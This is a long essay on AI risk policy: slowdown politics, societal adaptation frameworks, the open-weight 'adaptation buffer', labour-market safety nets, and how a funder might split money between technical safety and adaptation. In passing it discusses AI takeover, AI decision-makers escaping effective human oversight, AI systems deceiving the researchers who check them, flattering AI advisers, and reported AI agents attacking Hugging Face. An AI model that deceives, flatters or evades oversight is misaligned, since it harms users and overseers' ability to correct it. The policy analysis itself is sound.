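Others object to slowing down at all. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, sees no need for it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Nvidia would lose orders if companies trained fewer models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument about AI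 is public. His reply is less convincing about the details of a law, such as which companies it covers, and Amodei would leave those details to a regulator.

A voluntary agreement between competitors to slow down could also be illegal, because a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Legislation would remove the legal risk and cover companies that refused to join.

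President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, could pass. He also reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development.

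Wiblin also thinks a strong law will probably require another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack, so he wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. An incident would then trigger a response that had already been prepared. Drafting the law in advance would make r much shorter, but society would still have to suffer the incident first, and some incidents could be too severe to use as a warning.

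Planners should not extend their deadlines because of these proposals. If task length doubles every four months, a six-week delay across the whole industry would leave task length about 23% lower than without the delay, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. Anthropic's delay affects only one company, and that company's smaller research projects continue in the meantime. If Congress made a waiting period compulsory, the hospital group could recalculate its thresholds at the next quarterly review, using the doubling time the new measurements supported.

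## How societies reduce harm from AI capabilities that spread

Slowing the development of new models does little to stop existing capabilities from spreading. Rival developers learn to reproduce them at lower cost, and some publish models that anyone can download. A hospital group can't control this spread, but it can make an attack on its records less likely to succeed and easier to recover from.

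Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out a framework for reducing harm from AI capabilities that spread, an approach they call societal adaptation. To tell whether a measure counts, a planner can imagine that every criminal already has the AI model on a laptop. A separate copy of a hospital's records would be just as useful in that case, so keeping one is adaptation. A filter that makes a company's chatbot refuse to write attack code would achieve nothing, and Bernardi and colleagues call it a capability-modifying intervention because it changes what AI can do or who can use it.

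Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues expect such restrictions to get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

Safeguards can also fail. Some developers leave them out, and a small team can cheaply remove them from a model it has downloaded. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers. Even safeguards that work may block useful research, since a model that knows no virology is less useful to medical students as well as terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues still consider restrictions crucial, but want adaptation to address risks that restrictions miss.

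### The chain from capability to impact

Their framework divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the first harm or remedying the wider damage.

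Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with spear phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages written for a particular person. A weapons manufacturer could avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training staff to recognise the messages and letting very few people open sensitive files. If thieves still got in, false documents planted among the real ones would make the stolen material less useful to a foreign government.

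Criminal penalties count as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the crime, because the threat of punishment discourages attacks. Some remedies can do more than limit the damage. A worker who lost a job to AI would be better off financially if the compensation were more than the job had paid.

### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a new AI model can find unknown flaws in the software that hospital staff use to log in from home. A criminal gang gets a similar model, breaks into the hospital group's network and locks its patient records. The table follows this invented attack along the chain, with illustrative lead times.

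| Stage | Who can act | Measure | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development: a company trains the model | AI developer | Train the model to refuse requests for attack code | 3 months |
| Spread: a similar model becomes free to download | AI developer | Give makers of hospital software access to its own model first | 1 month |
| Use: the gang looks for hospitals to attack | Police and foreign governments | Agree to investigate and extradite attackers | 3 years |
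| Use | Hospital computer staff | Close remote logins that nobody needs | 1 month |
| First harm: the gang locks the records | Software supplier | Find and fix the flaw | 2 weeks |
| First harm | Hospital computer staff | Install the fix and restrict each account's access | 1 month |
| First harm | Chief operating officer | Replace scanners that no longer receive security updates | 12 months |
| Impact: doctors cancel operations and delay treatment | Head of computer security | Keep a separate copy of the records | 9 months |
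| Impact | Ward managers | Practise working on paper | 2 months |
| Impact | Regional health authority | Agree which hospitals will take diverted ambulances | 4 months |

The first two measures in the table change the capability or how it spreads, and the rest are adaptation. Nobody in the table controls every step. The hospital group can't repair its supplier's software or arrest a gang abroad, so its board should ask the supplier how quickly it fixes serious flaws and plan in case the answer is wrong. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for repairing damaged computer systems, both of which help regardless of what caused the failure.

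A simple formula shows how the three kinds of adaptation combine:

Expected loss = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × cost of each success

If the group expects two serious attempts over five years, each with a 10% chance of success and a loss of £20 million if it succeeds, its expected loss is £4 million. Cutting the number of attempts, their chance of success and the loss from each success by 30% would reduce the expected loss to about £1.4 million. If cheap AI then tripled the number of attempts, the expected loss would return to about £4.1 million. The group would have spent a good deal of money on these measures, but without them the expected loss would be £12 million.

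In the formula, attempts do not depend on the hospital's defences. In practice, a gang that finds one hospital well protected may attack another, so a measure may protect the hospital group more than it protects the country. This is a reason for governments to pay for fixes that every hospital can use.

### Elections, infrastructure and AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to three threats. They intend the cases to help with brainstorming, and don't claim that the threats are likely or that each measure is worth adopting.

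Someone could use AI-generated media to manipulate an election by making voters believe false things, so that the result no longer reflects what they want. Governments can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that a person is behind each account. Public awareness campaigns, records of where a photograph came from and tools that detect AI-generated media help voters avoid being misled. If there is strong evidence of manipulation, officials can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote, as Germany and Malawi have done. However, teaching people to doubt what they see may make it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

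The second case is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack electricity, communications or health care. International agreements can help police find and prosecute the attackers, but terrorists may care less about retaliation than a government would. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before an attack, and can share warnings. After an attack, spare systems, repair drills and compensation limit the damage. Adaptation looks strongest here, because engineers already know how to restart a power grid and the same preparations also help after storms.

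The third case can happen without anyone intending harm. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. The AI produces more work than people can check, so they rely on other AI systems to audit it. Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. Some of these decisions may be much worse than a person's, even if AI does better on average. At worst, people permanently lose control of society.

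Governments could forbid automation in some roles until AI has passed trials, much as they require trials of new medicines before sale. They could also require audits of the AI, protection for whistleblowers and human approval for certain decisions. If an AI decision-maker still caused harm, an agency could remove it from that role.

Adaptation is weakest in this third case. The remedy works only if people notice the problem and still have the power to remove the AI. Human approval is a weak defence when there is too much to read, as the software company found when its staff reviewed a shrinking share of its code. The defences that Bernardi and colleagues list also include research into making AI act as people wish. This is technical safety research, so this case still depends on work outside adaptation.

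Remedies are also weak against irreversible harm. Compensation helps a hospital that has lost money but does little for the victims of an engineered pandemic. For such threats, nearly all protection has to come from preventing the attack or stopping it early.

### The adaptation cycle

Adaptation takes more than a list of measures, because the threats keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle that society has to repeat:

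1. identify and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens;
2. identify possible responses and compare them;
3. carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

Resilience is society's capacity to keep doing this, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by the word.

The first step needs information from several sources. Plans for large training runs suggest where new capabilities will appear. Tests before a model's release show what it can do, and usage figures afterwards show who relies on it. Incident reports reveal harm that has already happened, although AI's part in it may be hard to trace. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted early in the cycle. They expected AI to get better at finding software flaws, so they funded work to protect infrastructure.

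The second step may require inventing something new, as it did with airbags. Planners also have to consider how a response would affect harmless uses of AI. For instance, the hospital group could stop staff from pasting text into any outside website, but doctors would then lose tools they use every day.

Societies often get stuck at the third step. People took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after the evidence was widely understood. Those who know about a risk may fail to convince those who have to act, the responsible institutions may lack money or skilled staff, and countries may not coordinate. Some harm may also become harder to undo during the delay. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of job losses that lead to political instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first wave of automation.

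Road safety is a more encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the framework's creators, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept rising. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags also made the cars safer, so adaptation explains only part of the decline. Motor vehicles had also been spreading for most of a century by then, and societies may have less time to adapt to AI.

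### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model files and building in safeguards.

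Toner bases her objection on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, so only a few companies can do it and governments can watch them. But matching last year's best model gets cheaper, and a terrorist who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for that, and will eventually be able to get one. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb required less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

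The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of the buffer. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Neither figure is specific to hacking.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one from the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six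 to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3 and a separate index of cyber capability. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

Within seven months of a capability's first appearance, the hospital group could install software fixes, practise working on paper and join an ambulance agreement. The records copy takes nine months, so the board would have to order it two to five months before any closed model had the capability. The new scanners would need a head start of five to eight months, and an extradition treaty would need more than two years. A buffer of this length therefore mainly helps organisations that have already done their slower preparations.

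Part of the buffer before open-weight models catch up may already be gone. AISI says two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. If open-weight models followed four to seven months later, they would have caught up between August and November. However, a large jump may take longer than usual to copy, and the US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Even so, the board shouldn't count on that extra time when it meets in December.

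The model lag is an imperfect measure of the buffer for other reasons too. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true lag would be nearly eight. A well-funded gang could immediately rent computers to run a large open-weight model, whereas Toner thinks it often takes a couple of years before a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a good laptop. The buffer could also end early if someone stole a closed model or found a technique that made existing open models much better at hacking.

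Attackers often need less time to adapt than defenders do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

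### Making the buffer longer

To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the release of open models with dangerous new capabilities and that researchers get better at forecasting those capabilities. She supports limited delays but rejects attempts to restrict access indefinitely. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a company gives a few users access first. This gives everyone else more time to adapt, though it isn't adaptation itself because it changes who has the capability.

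The buffer can start before a capability exists if forecasts show that the capability is close. OpenAI wrote in the safety report for its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Toner considered this warning clear enough to justify starting work on protections immediately. Her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories that can expand quickly. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting the best AI into defensive software and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says that she isn't an expert in either field and that specialists should choose the measures.

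A buffer can still be too short, and Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with controlling machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would prevent an AI takeover.

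### Adapting to lost work and income

The same chain can describe AI's effects on jobs. An employer uses AI to do a medical secretary's work, she loses her job, and she falls behind on rent. Governments can slow the replacement of workers, help her employer move her to another post, or replace some of her income. Sarma and colleagues warn in their RAND report that many of these measures depend on laws and payment systems that take years to build.

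OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) makes proposals that the company described as early and exploratory, and OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises them. The company wants governments to make existing benefits work properly at large scale, then pass rules that automatically increase cash support, training and wage insurance when AI's disruption exceeds a set threshold. It also proposes benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, higher taxes on capital and a public wealth fund. According to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, AI companies would provide the fund's initial money and Americans would later receive dividends.

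Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework in June and discussed the evidence for each measure. The table shows that evidence alongside what each measure needs in advance.

| Measure | What has to exist first | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically | A law that sets the trigger, and computer systems that can handle a surge in claims | Longer benefits did little to discourage job searches in the last two US crises |
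| Wage insurance, which tops up pay in a lower-paid new job | A law, funding and reliable pay records | Encouraging results in the United States, weaker ones in Canada and Germany |
| Training linked to particular employers | Instructors, and employers with vacancies | Significant income gains from short courses; mixed results from traditional government retraining |
| Tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff | Tax law and checks against fraud | Can save jobs in a crisis, but can also support unproductive firms |
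| Investment accounts for every citizen | A law, starting money and years of growth | Too slow to replace wages that people lose soon |

Unemployment insurance shows why administrative systems have to be ready first. Many American states still use old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. They took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. If AI caused a similar surge, a generous new law would be little help to workers whose claims were delayed. The investment accounts also need an early start, because the money in them needs time to grow.

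Anthropic ties its proposals to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, governments should prepare and start the accounts. At about 10%, they should extend benefits and expand retraining. Anthropic would also support rules at that level that slow the replacement of workers, provided the rules apply to every firm. If unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, society may need new taxes and a basic income or something similar, though the company isn't ready to recommend specific policies for that case.

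Unemployment is a late signal, however, because firms may stop hiring young people or cut pay long before the rate reaches 10%. Anthropic therefore also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in work. A state that needed two years to rebuild its claims system would have to begin while unemployment still looked normal. Governments also need to judge whether the job losses are temporary. Anthropic warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human labour fell permanently, because they would tie income more closely to having a job.

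### Outside criticism of the economic proposals

Both companies have a financial interest in how governments respond to AI. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its ideas while it faced growing competition and pressure from a planned share sale. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some critics see the proposals as cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company may well prefer a debate about future dividends to one about limits on its products. That is a reason to look for what the proposals leave out, but it doesn't show that automatic benefits are a bad idea.

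In *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, the American policy institute Searchlight supports much of the plan but makes a more practical objection to temporary help for "industry-specific displacement". Similarly narrow rules kept many workers from getting benefits under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US programme. AI would make such rules especially hard to apply. If a hospital introduced AI, merged two departments and lost part of its budget in the same year, a dismissed secretary could not easily prove which change was the cause. Searchlight wants Congress to expand programmes that help all unemployed people, which would avoid this problem and also be useful if AI progress slowed.

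Passing these programmes may be harder than designing them. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), OpenAI's ideas would become viable only if AI caused enough disruption to reshape America's political coalitions. If so, Congress would approve the large programmes at about the time people needed the money, before the systems to deliver it were ready. Repairing unemployment insurance is a more promising place to start, because legislators can support it without agreeing about AI.

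### Programmes under way

Some adaptation work has begun, mostly on measurement, training and research. AISI's tests of open-weight models are part of the first step of the cycle and have produced a figure that a hospital can use. Anthropic publishes an index of how people in different occupations use Claude, but it acknowledges that data from one firm cannot describe the whole economy. The British government offers AI skills courses and plans to research how AI will change jobs.

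The OpenAI Foundation's programme has the largest budget of these. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million to measure AI's economic effects, help workers through the transition and develop new ways to share the gains. They had no results to report and expected to name their first projects later in the year. OpenAI itself has offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses to its policy ideas and was still choosing whom to fund.

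These sums can pay for experiments but not for a safety net. If the foundation spent its entire $250 million on payments of $400 a week, it could support about 12,000 people for a year. The money could achieve much more by helping governments find out which schemes work before they have to pay for them nationally.

The figures published for these programmes so far are mostly counts of courses, applications and money committed, which don't show whether anyone is better protected. Siddarth and Zaremba say they will judge their projects by whether people get better work and more stability. To do that fairly, they will also need to track similar workers who received no help, because some of the people they helped would have found new jobs anyway.

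## Dividing effort between technical safety research and societal adaptation

A foundation that wants to reduce harm from AI can fund technical safety research, societal adaptation or both. Bernardi and colleagues think that people worried about the most advanced AI focus too much on changing the AI itself. They want more adaptation alongside that work, but they don't claim that the two deserve equal attention.

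### Four arguments for adaptation now

One developer's safeguards protect people only from that developer's models. The French company Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own safeguards. Even if some countries made safeguards compulsory, others probably wouldn't. This is a strong reason not to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse, because a criminal can choose the least protected model. It is a weaker reason to put less effort into technical research, because one laboratory can publish a method that every careful developer then adopts. Researchers are also working on safeguards that are harder to remove, such as "unlearning", which strips dangerous knowledge from a model.

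AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still put people out of work or help the owner seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a human takeover using AI could come before a takeover by AI, because seizing power is easier for someone who already has some. Developers could reduce this risk by training AI to refuse to help with extreme power grabs, even legal ones. They would have to decide in advance what the AI should do if, for example, a president gave it an order that might break the constitution. Training AI to refuse tasks wouldn't protect a medical secretary's job, because a hospital would have no use for an AI that wouldn't draft letters. The argument for societal adaptation is therefore stronger for job losses than for power grabs.

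Some remedies for concentrated power also fall outside adaptation because they change who has the capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, want to spread data centres across democratic countries and keep the best AI available to many parties.

Institutions also change slowly. To show why this matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological and political changes squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. More recently, the American drug regulator met to discuss the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' notice.

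Slow institutions are a reason to start adaptation work early, but they also mean that some of it would come too late to be worth funding. The foundation might do better to fund work on removing the delays, for example through a rule that lets a regulator meet at a day's notice in an emergency.

The argument for societal adaptation that depends least on forecasts is that it already helps. For example, keeping a separate copy of its records protects a hospital from criminals today. But this benefit also gives hospitals, insurers and governments their own reasons to pay for the copy, and a defence that works against today's attackers may fail against far more capable AI.

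### The case for technical safety first

If an AI system more capable than people had goals of its own, it could find and corrupt the hospital group's spare records before anyone noticed a problem. Other adaptation measures might also offer no protection against such a system. If technical research failed to prevent this situation, the foundation could lose everything it had achieved elsewhere.

Greg Colbourn made a version of this argument when Moorhouse and MacAskill announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 90% if someone builds superintelligence. He concludes, though, that the world should enforce a moratorium, because he doubts that anyone can align such a system. He thinks alignment would need a success rate with at least "13 9s" (99.99999999999%). Another commenter, Sharmake, thought one or two nines might be enough.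 If Colbourn is right about alignment, more money for technical research would achieve little, and the failure of adaptation would be a reason to stop building AI.

Moorhouse replied that a danger can threaten everything else without deserving the whole budget. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin the preparations, but couples don't spend most of their wedding money on car safety. Colbourn answered that crashes are rare, and offered a different comparison, in which one of the couple is about to leave on a mission to Mars that half the engineers among the guests expect to be fatal.

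Moorhouse also compared two people who put the risk of takeover at 60% and 1%. If the same effort achieves equal progress on either problem, the first person should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second. She should value other work about 0.4 times as highly, because she thinks people have a 40% chance of staying in control rather than 99%. Moorhouse used these figures to suggest that the disagreement may be less sharp than it looks. But dividing a budget depends on the relative value of the two kinds of work, so the first person should favour work against takeover about 150 times as strongly as the second (60 divided by 0.4). Their views about takeover will probably affect how they divide the money more than any of the four arguments for adaptation.

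People who put technical safety first also say that adaptation has plenty of other funders. This is true of hospital security and unemployment benefits, which people would want even without advanced AI. But technical safety has wealthy backers too. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill estimates that some employers pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. Public campaigning about AI pays far less and attracts more hostility. A foundation should therefore look for gaps in both areas. For example, it could pay outsiders to check developers' safety claims, because developers have less reason to fund such checks than research that improves their products.

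### What can wait for aligned AI

Another argument for prioritising technical safety is that aligned AI could do the rest of the work later. If alignment fails, people lose control and no other preparation will matter, but if it succeeds, superintelligent AI can work out how to share wealth, control weapons and retrain workers. On this view, a foundation should put off everything except alignment.

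MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If such AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, a foundation gains little by paying chemists to search for them by hand. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology, and on technology that shapes people's preferences, until later, but they want a few people to become experts now in case those technologies affect more urgent problems.

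Other work can't wait, for the reasons in this table. The examples come from their paper.

| Why the work can't wait | Example | What people could do now |
|---|---|---|
| The problem comes before AI can solve it | Someone uses moderately capable AI to take control of a country | Set up institutions that prevent one group from taking control |
| Early decisions set precedents | Governments are writing rules on autonomous weapons and space | Argue for limits while the rules are still open |
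| The response takes years | Treaties, training for officials, and replacing irresponsible leaders | Start negotiating and training |
| People will agree only before they know who has won | The United States and China promise to share the benefits of superintelligence | Make the agreement while either side could lose |

The last reason is that countries might agree to share power before they know who will win. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to agree to share and less reason to keep an earlier promise to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard. Without a way to enforce the deal, a government that signed early would gain little.

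Precedents can last a long time. The last major space treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make important new agreements by about 2027, but they based that date mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants, so outsiders can't easily check it. They would rather postpone some problems. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until people had used advanced AI to think through the consequences.

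Early work can also determine whether AI helps when people need it. In 2025, American and British officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. If a health ministry still had that problem during a pandemic, it might lack superintelligent advice that private companies were already using. Developers' choices also matter, because a minister could be worse off with an AI adviser that flatters them than with no AI adviser.

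A foundation can use the same reasoning to decide which adaptation measures to fund now. Course materials for retraining bookkeepers can wait, because a later AI system could write them in minutes. The foundation would need to start now on hospital drills, because staff have to practise, and on a law on unemployment benefits.

Organisations could sort technical safety research this way too. If future AI can run an experiment in an afternoon, they needn't spend two years on it now. But they can't safely hand alignment research to an AI system that may be deceiving them. They need ways to detect deception first, so they should fund that work before experiments that later AI could easily run.

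### Replies to the argument about waiting

A sympathetic reply, *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, calls the paper's main thesis "probably right". Its author hopes Forethought, which published the paper, will offer him a job, so the endorsement is not very independent.

Colbourn's main objection is that the paper assumes people can align superintelligence. He is right that early work on space law would be worthless after an AI takeover, but this reduces the work's expected value only in proportion to the risk. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 30% should still see a 70% chance of facing the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't propose neglecting takeover, which they include among the problems that need attention before superintelligence can help.

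In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill proposes that about 15% of people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, should work mainly on causes outside its usual ones, with that share rising to 30% or more. The usual causes already include AI safety, while the newer ones include AI-assisted coups, the character of AI systems and space governance. Only some of the work on these newer causes is societal adaptation, so his figures don't show how much effort adaptation should receive.

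He thinks an additional person will generally do more good in these newer areas than in technical safety. However, few organisations in these areas are ready to take people on. He therefore expects most people to follow other careers for now and be ready to switch, while a smaller group does the first research and builds the organisations. A foundation that offered these areas a large sum immediately might find few good projects to fund.

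### How many people work on each

The most detailed staff count available is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong. It measures full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| Area | Organisations | Full-time equivalents in 2025 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 67 active | about 600 | Making language models safe, studying how models work internally, and similar research |
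| Non-technical AI safety | 49 | about 500 | Policy, governance and advocacy |

The second row is not a count of people working on adaptation. Much AI policy work concerns rules for developers that change the AI or who can use it, such as compulsory tests before release. The count also leaves out people who help society adapt but don't work for an AI safety organisation, such as hospital emergency planners.

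The figures are rough even for the areas they cover. The post's author looked at each organisation's website, LinkedIn pages and research, then made an intuitive guess. One reader found an organisation listed twice. Another noticed that revisions had consistently raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The author replied that some of the upward revision came from a simpler method, which assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. This makes the field look larger in its early years and so probably understates its growth.

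The post has no spending figures. The OpenAI Foundation's initial $250 million for economic adaptation is large, but we can't tell from one programme how much funders spend on either area. Any total would also depend heavily on what counts as adaptation. Spending on adaptation would look enormous if it included all hospital computer security, but might look tiny if it included only projects with "AI" in the title.

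Climate policy similarly divides effort between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The estimate shows that people can measure such a split once they agree on definitions, but it doesn't make 27% the right share for AI.

### Where the next pound does most good

A funder should put each extra pound wherever it will achieve more, even if the other problem is larger. The larger problem may already have enough money, or there may be little anyone can do about it. Suppose the foundation has £10 million to award in grants of £2 million. The table gives invented scores for how much each successive grant would reduce expected harm if transformative AI arrived in 2033. The scores fall because the foundation funds the best project in each area first.

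| Area | 1st grant | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Adaptation | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The five best grants score 12, 10, 9, 7 and 6. The foundation should therefore spend £6 million on technical safety and £4 million on adaptation, for a total score of 44. Spending everything on technical safety would score only 33, even though each successive technical safety grant scores higher than the corresponding adaptation grant.

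An equal split would score about 43.5, if half a grant achieves half as much. The foundation would lose very little by getting the split slightly wrong, and much more by ignoring one area. This is a reasonable defence of equal attention for a funder who can't estimate the scores well, provided that the gains in both areas diminish at similar rates.

If the foundation could divide its money into any amounts, the best split would satisfy:

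T′(x) = A′(M − x)

Here M is the budget, x is the amount spent on technical safety, and T′ and A′ are the gains from the next pound spent on technical safety and adaptation. When these gains are equal, moving a pound from one to the other achieves nothing. Sometimes they never become equal. For example, someone who thinks adaptation is useless against the main danger would expect even the first pound spent on it to achieve less than the last pound spent on technical safety, and so would spend nothing on adaptation.

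How useful each grant turns out to be depends on when AI arrives. If it arrived in 2029, many adaptation grants would be paying for laws and training that were still unfinished. If it arrived in 2045, much of today's technical research might concern designs that developers had abandoned. The percentages below are again invented.

| AI arrives | Value technical grants keep | Value adaptation grants keep | Technical safety | Adaptation |
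|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 80% | 40% | £8 million | £2 million |
| 2033 | 100% | 100% | £6 million | £4 million |
| 2045 | 50% | 100% | £4 million | £6 million |

The foundation can weight these dates by probability instead of picking one. With probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, technical grants keep 79% of their value on average and adaptation grants keep 82%. The best split is then £6 million and £4 million, as it was for 2033.

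Whether an early arrival date favours technical safety depends on how long each project takes. MacAskill estimates that a typical 20-year-old student needs about three years before contributing much to AI safety. With arrival in 2029, technical grants that paid for doctoral students might keep only 20% of their value, while adaptation grants that paid for hospital drills and spare copies of records might keep 90%. In that case, the foundation should reverse the first row of the table and spend £8 million on adaptation.

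Other funders' spending can also change the best split. If the health ministry paid for the two best adaptation projects, the foundation's first adaptation grant would score 5 instead of 10. The foundation should then spend £8 million on technical safety if arrival is in 2033. If the ministry paid for different projects, the original split would still be best.

Staff are harder to move between technical safety and adaptation than money is. A machine-learning researcher may be excellent at testing models but of little use in rebuilding an unemployment claims system. A hospital group can't improve the alignment of the models it buys, so nearly all its own effort should go into adaptation, however likely its board thinks an AI takeover is. An AI developer is in the opposite position, because it can change its models much more easily than it can change hospitals or labour law.

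### When one helps the other, and when they conflict

The scoring so far has been separate for the two kinds of work, but some projects serve both. When Britain's AI Security Institute measures how well a model can hack, researchers learn whether the model's safeguards need work, and hospitals learn what attackers may soon be able to do. If a £2 million evaluation project scored 4 in each area, its combined score of 8 would put it ahead of the foundation's third technical grant. A funder with a separate budget for each area might reject the project under both.

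Technical safety research can also make it easier for countries to reach agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if governments could verify how an AI system would behave, they could better judge the threat it posed and more easily sign a treaty about it. Societal adaptation can also help safety researchers. A hospital that records what an AI agent did before the agent made a mistake gives them evidence that a laboratory test might never produce.

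The most worrying conflict is that a developer could use adaptation to justify releasing an unsafe model. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a better-prepared society could enjoy more of the benefits of openly available models with less of the harm. That is sensible if the preparation works. But suppose better defences halve the harm from each misuse, and the developer responds with a release that triples the number of misuses. Total harm would rise by 50%. The developer would gain customers while hospitals and the public bore the extra losses.

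A regulator should ask for separate evidence about each danger before accepting this reason for a release. A successful recovery drill shows that a hospital can survive an attack on its records, but not that the country could cope with an engineered virus or that anyone could regain control of a misaligned system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out other conflicts. Combining all advanced AI development in one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give a few people great power. Granting legal rights to AI systems might give them less reason to seize power, but it could rule out some of the methods researchers use to align them.

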